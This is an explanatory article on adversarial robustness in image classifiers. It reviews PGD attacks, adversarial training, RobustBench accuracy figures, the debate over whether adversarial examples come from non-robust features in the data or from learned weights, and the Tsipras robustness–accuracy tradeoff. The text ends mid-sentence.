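# Adversarial robustness in learned weights and in input features

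## What are adversarial examples, weights and features?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it although its true class stays the same. The input is usually a photograph. For example, a neural network correctly labels a picture of a horse, but after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts that most people would not notice, the network labels it "truck". An ordinary image classifier that labels about 95% of a standard set of test images correctly can get all of them wrong after an attacker alters them.

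The best-known remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images and recomputes the attacks as the network changes. It helps a lot but is far from a complete fix. Ordinary training, on unchanged images, is called clean training. Adversarial examples are now routine to produce, but Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, still describe their mechanism as poorly understood.

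### How small is a small change?

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, frog, truck and so on). Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives an image as a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number is between 0 and 255, or between 0 and 1 after division by 255.

We write $x$ for that list, $\delta$ for the list of changes and $f$ for the classifier. In the definition that Stevinson and colleagues use, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, $f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)$, and a human would still give the picture its original class. Here $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the size of the change, which is measured by the norm $\|\delta\|_p$. A norm reduces the 3,072 separate changes to a single number, and two norms matter here.

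- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. The usual CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255, so every value in the picture may go up or down by as much as 8 levels out of 255, and all of them may do so at once. The result looks like faint grain over the whole image.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add them up, take the root. The usual limit is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the attacker can share it out at will. Spent on one colour value of one pixel, it moves that value by about 127 levels. Spread evenly over the picture, it moves each value by only 2.3.

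If an image had just two values, the images within the $\ell_\infty$ limit would form a square around it, and those within the $\ell_2$ limit would form a circle. Under the usual limits, changing every value by the full 8 levels that the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows gives a change with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, three and a half times the $\ell_2$ limit. Robust accuracies measured under the two limits are therefore not comparable.

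Neither norm measures whether the picture still looks like a horse. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their own best network within the 8/255 limit and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The assumption that an attack within the limit leaves the true class unchanged therefore mostly holds at 8/255.

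### Finding the change, and training against it

Both attacks and training work on the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when a network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a low probability for the image $x$. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two into one formula:

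$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The "max" is the highest loss that any change within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ can cause on an image. Training averages these worst losses over the data $\mathcal{D}$ and chooses the weights that make the average lowest. Without the "max", the formula describes clean training.

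Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a limit of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. One round goes like this:

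1. Start from a random point within the limit. Suppose one colour value was 100 in the original and starts at 103.
2. Compute the gradient, which is, for each of the 3,072 values, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up.
3. Ignore how large each rate is, keep its sign, and move every value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. The example value goes to 105.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from its original. If the sign stays positive, the example value goes on to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108.
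5. After the seventh step, update the network's weights on the resulting image with its original label.

The next time the same image comes up, the weights have changed and the attack starts again from scratch. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$ and needs much less computation, but when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on its output at this limit, the networks fitted those particular images and showed no robustness to PGD.

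Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing much worse changes by restarting it from 100,000 random points for several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up reasonably well. They measured 45.8% accuracy under their PGD attack for a CIFAR-10 network, and the public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses a stronger set of attacks, lists a network from the same work at 44.04%.

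### How robust are the best networks?

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when an attacker may change the images within the limit. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because it covers only the attacks that were tried. RobustBench therefore tests every network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and corrects the figure when someone finds a better attack. One such correction lowered an entry from 18.5% to 7.4%.

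On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network on the list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit. The best robust networks for each year compare with it as follows.

| Year given on RobustBench | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
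| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The last row is still the record on this leaderboard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) checked all 98 networks on the leaderboard in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. A rival figure of 75.28% is for a version of the Bartoldson network with an extra filtering operation, and a stronger attack lowers it to 73.10%.

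Robustness also reduces accuracy on unchanged images. Bunzel matched the robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

The record network trained on 300 million synthetic images, and adding more would not help much. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% because some attacked images no longer match their labels. They estimate human performance at about the same level. Reaching 90% with current methods would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for the record network. The record of 73.71% is therefore better compared with a ceiling of about 90% than with 100%.

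### Weights and activations

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron has a weight vector $w$, a list with one number per input. It multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant $b$, and (in the most common type, the ReLU) replaces a negative result with zero:

$$\text{activation} = \max(0,\; w\cdot x + b)$$

After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activation varies with the image. The activations of a whole layer form another list of numbers, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The next layer takes this list as its input, so the weight vector of a neuron deep in the network is in the space of the previous layer's activations.

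Many small weights can together create a serious weakness to input changes that are too small to see. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ raises the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ the most by moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the sum by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. For example, suppose a neuron reads all 3,072 values of an image with weights of size 0.02. At the 8/255 limit, changing one value moves the sum by 0.0006, and changing all of them this way moves it by 1.9.

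### What people mean by "feature"

The literature on adversarial examples uses "feature" for three different objects, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from sliding between them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from the input to a real number, without reference to a network. Examples include how furry the animal in a picture looks and any formula over the pixels, even one that is meaningless to a human. Such an input feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if a small adversarial change can undo that correlation.

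People who study the insides of networks usually use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations. If a layer represents concepts linearly, its activation vector is approximately a sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the direction that stands for concept $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they acknowledge is slightly circular. They found that defining features as arbitrary functions was too permissive, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". A feature direction may run along one neuron's axis or diagonally across many neurons. Feature directions may also overlap, and some must when a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions,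 which is called superposition.

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) use "feature" in yet another sense, writing of "features (i.e. the hidden weights)". They mean a neuron's weight vector, a list of parameters that exists whether or not the network is processing an image.

A single neuron shows how these come apart. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, consider a neuron with two inputs, which one can think of as the activations of two neurons in the layer before. The neuron's job is to report a quantity $y$, which appears in the inputs along the direction $(1,0)$. An unrelated random quantity $n$, the distractor, appears along $(1,1)$. The inputs are therefore $x_1 = y+n$ and $x_2 = n$, and the way to recover $y$ is to subtract one from the other. So:

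- the input feature is the function $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$;
- the feature direction, along which the inputs move when $y$ changes, is $(1,0)$;
- the weight vector is $(1,-1)$.

The weight vector is at 45 degrees to the direction of $y$, the feature the neuron detects. It has to be perpendicular to the distractor's direction, so if that direction changed, the weights would have to change too, even if the direction of $y$ stayed the same. $y$ has no effect on the second input, but someone who saw only the weights would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects a low second input.

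If the distractor is replaced with patternless noise, equally strong in every direction, no choice of weights can cancel the noise, and the smallest weight vector that responds correctly to $y$ is $(1,0)$. The weight vector then lies along the feature direction, and multiplying the inputs by it gives the input feature, so calling all three "the feature" does little harm. Kindermans and colleagues tested the neurons of VGG16, an image classifier, and found that directions learned from the data captured more of the relevant signal than the weight vectors did, which suggests that real networks resemble the case with distractors.

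Whether single neurons stand for single concepts is a separate question that researchers still debate. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that larger models need more neurons per word fragment, though a smaller share of the total. Even a neuron that stands for a single concept can have a weight vector that points away from that concept, as the subtracting neuron's does.

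### Patterns in the data, or something training adds?

The subtracting neuron also illustrates the dispute over where adversarial examples come from. An attacker who can change each input by $\varepsilon$ can move the neuron's output by $2\varepsilon$. With weights $(1,0)$, the attacker could move it by only $\varepsilon$. The extra vulnerability is visible in the second weight, $-1$. But that weight is there because of the data, since a neuron without it would output $y+n$ and do worse on ordinary inputs.

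Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial vulnerability in real networks is broadly of this kind. In their account, the data contain patterns that predict the label but are easily disturbed by small changes, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that training also adds something to the weights that accuracy does not require. In the setting they analyse, a robust network exists that fits the clean data just as well as the fragile one that clean training produces. The fragility arises because clean training gradually adds to each neuron's weights a small component spread over very many data patterns.

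The two accounts are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues allow for causes besides non-robust features, and Allen-Zhu and Li call theirs one of the causes. But the accounts imply different effects of adversarial training. If adversarial examples arise from the patterns available in the data, adversarial training should make a network rely on different patterns. If they arise from what clean training adds to the weights, adversarial training should remove only a small part of each weight vector.

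## Do adversarial examples come from patterns in the data?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to easily disturbed patterns that help predict the class of new images as well as the training images. If this is right, better training on the same data would not remove adversarial examples unless it also steered the network away from these patterns.

### Useful features and robustly useful ones

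The definitions are for a problem with two classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every input feature $f$ so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data $\mathcal{D}$. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so the average measures how well the feature predicts the label. It cannot exceed 1. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

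$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, and "inf" is the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

For a linear feature $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ lowers the second average from $\rho$ to $\rho - \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For the earlier neuron with 3,072 small weights, this reduction is 1.9. If the neuron's weighted sum has variance one, the average under attack is at best $1 - 1.9 = -0.9$, so the feature points to the wrong class on average, though it may still be an excellent feature on ordinary images.

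A feature that is useful on average can also mislead on particular images without any attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images that robust networks classify better than standard networks do, and attributes this to non-robust features.

The definitions do not mention weights, but Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which the data determine the weights. Two classes form Gaussian clouds with centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes their spread. The best classifier has the weight vector $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. For example, one measurement might average 1 in the positive class with a standard deviation of 1, while a second, independent measurement averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative, but their weights are 1 and 10 because the second varies less. Its small scale also means that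 a change of 0.2 is enough to move it from the average of one class to that of the other.

Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit leaves $\mu$ alone and, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.73. The classifier still uses both measurements, but it no longer leans on the fragile one. Nothing was wrong with the original weights as far as accuracy goes. They were the best possible for clean data.

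### Rebuilding the data to hold only robust features

If fragile patterns in the data are the cause, clean training on data without them should give a robust network. Nobody can simply delete such patterns from a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build new images:

1. Take a training image, say of a ship, and record the activations of the robust network's second-to-last layer. The final layer classifies from these alone, so they contain every feature that the network uses.
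2. Pick another training image at random, say of a frog, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps until it produces nearly the same activations as the ship.
3. Label the result "ship", do the same for every other training image, and train a new network on the collection in the ordinary way.

The starting picture was chosen at random, so whatever is left of the frog has no relation to the label, and only features that the robust network uses should predict it. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They tested on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with $\ell_2$ limits on the size of the adversarial changes.

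| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Clean, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Clean, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

So clean training can produce a partly robust network if the data are different. That counts against any theory that clean training makes a network fragile regardless of the data. But at the 0.5 limit, the network has less than a third of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one. Some of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and real photographs. At the 0.25 limit, the network classified 62.49% of unseen rebuilt images correctly, compared with 48.27% of real ones.

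Later tests make the result look even weaker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and found 18.93% robust accuracy at the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, not much below the original figure, which was already low. Random flips and crops during training affected robust accuracy more than the choice of attack did, raising it from 8.24% to 19.49%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a network on a robust dataset and tested it with $\ell_\infty$ limits. At 3/255, it had 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At the usual 8/255, it had only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

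The experiment also provides little evidence about weights. A robust network helped to make the robust dataset, so the images are not just the originals with something removed, and they may carry over that network's way of responding to pictures. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture, which rules out a literal copy of the weights but not a copy of the behaviour. They also measured only accuracy, which could look the same if the rebuilt images just gave clean training less opportunity to build up dense mixtures, the small, spread-out weight components that Allen-Zhu and Li blame for adversarial examples.

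### Learning from wrong labels

The other experiment is more surprising and provides better evidence. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until an ordinary network put it in a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. The changes stayed within the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, so to a person the images look like mislabelled photographs. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

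In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they used the next class in the list, so every horse was labelled "ship" and every ship "truck". All the "ship" pictures in this version show horses. A network that learns the shape of a horse from them will call real horses "ship" and score close to zero on the ordinary test. A network trained on these pictures can recognise real ships only if the tiny changes made to the horse pictures contain something that real ships also have.

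With random labels, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, and with shifted labels 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The network trained on shifted CIFAR-10 labels gave test images the shifted label (such as "ship" for a horse) only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the invisible pattern than on the visible object. Ilyas and colleagues then built the shifted dataset with an adversarially trained network, which usually gives the same answer despite such small attacks. The new network trained on this dataset classified 5.8% of the test images correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label.

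Others have found the same effect, though its size varies a good deal. For shifted labels on CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues measured 33.4%. Nakkiran (2019) measured 33.2% in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, and Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) measured 21.9% in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images.

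The online journal Distill published Nakkiran's paper in 2019 alongside several other comments. One of these, Goh (2019), *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack moves it 0.1 towards the label, and a new network could learn from that change. Goh estimated that robust features explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that with shifted labels, the robust feature points strongly to the wrong class, and a change of 0.1 cannot outweigh it. That seems right, so the 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels is the number to rely on.

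It is harder to tell how much of this result comes from the data and how much from the first network, because the new network learned from changes computed using the first network's weights. In another of the comments, Eric Wallace noted that networks can learn from a different network's wrong answers in much stranger settings. For example, a network can learn to read handwritten digits from pictures of clothing. On this reading, the new network copies the first one's behaviour. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that something like this happens, but not through the weights, since the experiment works between different architectures. They added that copied behaviour could not do well on new photographs unless it used patterns that are in those photographs. The experiment therefore shows that small attacks contain patterns that predict real labels, but not how much of the first network's vulnerability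 those patterns account for.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a geometric explanation that does not rely on features. In this model, all natural images lie on a thin sheet, and a network's decision boundary runs very close to it, just above the pictures of guacamole and just below the pictures of cats. An attacker makes a guacamole picture count as "cat" by moving it slightly upward, across the boundary. A second network that trains on the moved picture with the label "cat" has to put its boundary just below that picture, almost where the first network's boundary was, so it also classifies the original images correctly. The paper presents this as an alternative that need not contradict Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to interference between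 overlapping feature directions inside the network.

### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture. Patterns in the data would explain this, because separately trained networks would tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on shifted-label images made with a single ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of that architecture.

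Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples that fool only one network. At each step, his attack moves the image towards the wrong class for the target network and, at the same time, towards the true class for ten other networks that differ from it only in their random starting weights. In his $\ell_\infty$ tests at 8/255:

- Ordinary PGD fooled the target network 99.6% of the time, and a newly trained network gave the same wrong answer 52.1% of the time.
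- His attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time and the new network 0.8% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with his own images. The new network classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. It had learned to call horses "ship", as one would naively expect, because the changes to the images contained nothing else to learn from. This result is hard to explain with the dimpled picture. His attacks also push images over the target network's boundary, so a second network should be able to recover that boundary from them, but it did not.

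Nakkiran also gave an example of fragility in data that has no fragile pattern, on any reasonable definition of the term. Every image is all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels. With black as $-1$ and white as $+1$, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a network on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 were then enough to flip its answer on almost all test images. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust. The weakness came from the later part of training, when the network fitted the wrong labels.

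Engstrom and colleagues accept all of this. They say they never meant that adversarial examples come only from useful features, or only from the dataset. The other kind, which they call "bugs", is in effect a problem with the weights. The network puts a large weight on a feature that doesn't help with natural images, and the attacker changes that feature slightly. They claim that fixing every such bug would still leave adversarial examples, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain.

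Nakkiran's other objection is to the definition of a non-robust feature, and it matters more for whether adversarial examples come from the data or the weights. He says that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Adding a term that is zero on every natural image but grows steeply as soon as an image departs from them produces such a feature. The new feature predicts labels exactly as well as the old one, but a tiny change to the image ruins its prediction. So every dataset has useful non-robust features, and finding one is not evidence about that dataset in particular. The added term would be a property of the network, whose weights can respond to directions in which natural images never vary. No test on natural images would reveal that response.

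Goh made a similar construction in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows it, but they cite the shifted-label experiment in their defence. An attack on such a combined feature flips only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked images would learn nothing that helps with real ones, but the network in the experiment did. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition captures, and it is better to think of a non-robust feature as whatever makes that experiment work than as anything that satisfies the two formulas.

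To measure how common the bugs are in practice, Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of each network from different starting weights and measured how much an attack on the original changed the copies' average prediction. They scaled this change so that a score of 1 is the typical difference between two unattacked images, one from each class. A score near 0 means the attack exploited something peculiar to one network. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks that scored below 0.10.

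| $\ell_\infty$ limit | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | 3.5% |

Against an ordinary network, the weakest attacks mostly exploit bugs, while practically every PGD attack at the usual limit of 8/255 exploits something that the copies share. Nakkiran showed that bugs also exist at 8/255, but an attacker has to search for them deliberately. The results for the robust network, in the right-hand column, are harder to explain by the data alone. Crawford and colleagues stress that adversarial training protects against bugs, and far fewer attacks on the robust network succeed. But more than a third of those that succeed at 8/255 exploit something specific to that network.

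Random flips, crops and colour changes give a second way to distinguish ordinary adversarial examples from those made with Nakkiran's method. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary examples were still classified with the attacker's chosen label, while 85.7% of those made with Nakkiran's method were again classified correctly.

The score counts anything the five networks share as a property of the data, but they also share an architecture and a training procedure. If clean training produced the same flaw in the weights of all five, the score would misclassify it as a data feature.

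### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

Li and colleagues doubt that a pattern should be called a real feature if it helps only with labels. They trained networks on the robust dataset and the non-robust control dataset described above, using three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of one picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. The researchers then added a single linear layer, trained it to classify, and divided the accuracy by what the same procedure achieves with ordinary photographs. They also included ordinary training with labels, and recorded the lowest of the four results for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has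 200 classes, it was 0.672 and 0.134.

They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts and that each kind of training seems to have its own. They also extracted non-robust features from a contrastively trained network, and images made from these features gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive training but 18.71% with ordinary training. Attacks also transfer poorly between kinds of training. An attack computed from the contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. Some of that gap is due to the details of the contrastive objective, however, since an attack using a simplified version lowered the accuracy to 33.20%.

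None of this refutes Ilyas and colleagues, who define a pattern as useful if it predicts the label, as these patterns do. But it does narrow their claim, because training determines whether a network relies on the patterns in the data. Their position allows for this, since they say that some architectures might be unable to learn some of the patterns.

Li and colleagues also took the poor results of the robust dataset as a sign that vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data. Crawford and colleagues disagree. If bugs were responsible, most attacks on a network trained on the robust dataset should affect only that network, but at 8/255 only 9.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10. The rest exploited patterns that the copies shared. Crawford and colleagues then used this network to build another dataset, and its images looked like those built from an ordinary network. The network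 had apparently gone back to fragile features, although its training images came from a robust network. Their explanation is that robust features are partly made up of fragile ones, so a dataset cannot contain robust features without fragile ones.

### How separate are robust and non-robust features?

Springer and colleagues had proposed much the same thing in 2021. A fragile pattern might be an accident of the dataset, unrelated to what the picture shows, or it might be a small piece of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts "dog" well but is easy to disturb. To find out whether networks use the meaningful kind, they tested networks trained on wrong-label images, which should have learned only fragile features. The test images were rebuilt from robust networks and should have contained only robust features. If fragile and robust features were unrelated,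 the networks could do no better than guess.

The networks did better than guessing, but not by much. On CIFAR-10, those trained with random wrong labels scored between 21.4% and 23.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. Leakage of robust features could explain some of that. With shifted labels, where leakage cannot help, the scores were 11.1% to 14.3%, barely above guessing, although any reliance on visible features should have pushed them below 10%. The nine-class ImageNet results are more convincing, at 21.8% to 24.4% with shifted labels, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Some fragile features are evidently fragments of robust ones, but the experiment does not show what proportion.

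Springer and colleagues also tested an ordinary network on test images they had rebuilt from other networks. It classified 79.9% correctly when the images were rebuilt from a slightly robust network, but 58.3% when they were rebuilt from another ordinary network. The researchers infer that different networks agree more on robust features than on fragile ones. These figures may overstate the difference, because images rebuilt from an ordinary network still look like the random picture they started from, and that picture's visible content probably misleads the network under test.

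If fragile features are often pieces of meaningful ones, an attack should contain traces of recognisable objects. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for these traces in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they generated attacks with 270 different networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 changes. The change from a single network looks like noise, but the average looks like a faint negative of the object in the photograph, such as the outline of a shark. People who saw only the averaged changes picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing.

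The recognisable part of the changes also reduces accuracy the most. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the unchanged photographs correctly. When the averaged changes were applied only inside the outline of the object, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. When they were applied only to the background, which covers a larger area, accuracy fell to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

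Menn and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the wrong-label experiment, because the new network may learn from faint but meaningful shapes that match the new labels. The explanation can only be partial because the negatives appear when an attacker wants any wrong answer, while the wrong-label experiment needs attacks that aim for a particular class. The visible traces of those attacks were subtler. When the two classes were similar, as with a hen turned into a cock, the averaged change enlarged and reddened the crest. When they were very different, as with a car and a snake, the changes from different networks tended to cancel out. Averaging over 270 networks also removes whatever is peculiar to each one, so it favours the patterns they share. A single network's attack still looks like noise, and the averages do not show how much of that noise comes from patterns in the photographs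 and how much from that network's own weights.

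## Does adversarial training change the features, or only how much each one counts?

A network can reduce its dependence on fragile patterns by computing different features, or by computing the same features and giving the fragile ones less weight. A linear classifier can only do the second, because its features are the inputs themselves and training sets only their weights.

### When only the weights can change

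A linear classifier with weights $w$ answers with the sign of $w\cdot x$ (leaving out the constant). With labels $y=\pm1$, the margin $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the answer is right. As with the earlier neuron that reads 3,072 values, an attacker does the most damage by moving every input by the full $\varepsilon$, here with $\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$. The margin that remains is

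$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

The reduction is the same for every image, so a linear classifier can be trained adversarially by subtracting $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ from every margin, without running an attack. Each unit of weight on feature $i$ then adds $\mathbb{E}[y x_i]$ to the average margin and subtracts $\varepsilon$, so a feature is roughly worth using only if its correlation with the label exceeds $\varepsilon$.

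Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data for which this matters a great deal. In a version with 401 measurements per example, one measurement is strong, equaling the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other 400 are weak, each with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a variance of 1. Each weak measurement has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the average of all 400 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$. The mean of that average is therefore two standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign about 97.7% of the time.

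If an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.2 against the label, the average of the weak measurements has a mean of 0.1 on the wrong side of zero and is right about 2.3% of the time. The strong measurement moves from 1 to 0.8 and keeps its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong measurement only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak measurements | 97.7% | 2.3% |
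| Best combination for clean data | 99.2% | 7.5% |

The best combination for clean data gives the strong measurement a weight of 2.94 and each weak one 0.2. Its average margin is 10.6. The absolute weights add up to 82.9, so the attack reduces the margin by 16.6, of which 16 comes from the weak measurements.

A better classifier would not help. Suppose the strong measurement is $+1$ and the weak ones point to $-1$. In clean data this is nearly always a $-1$ example with a wrong strong measurement, so an accurate classifier must predict $-1$. But the attacker can produce the same combination from an ordinary $+1$ example. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, because the strong measurement is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however much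 data it trains on.

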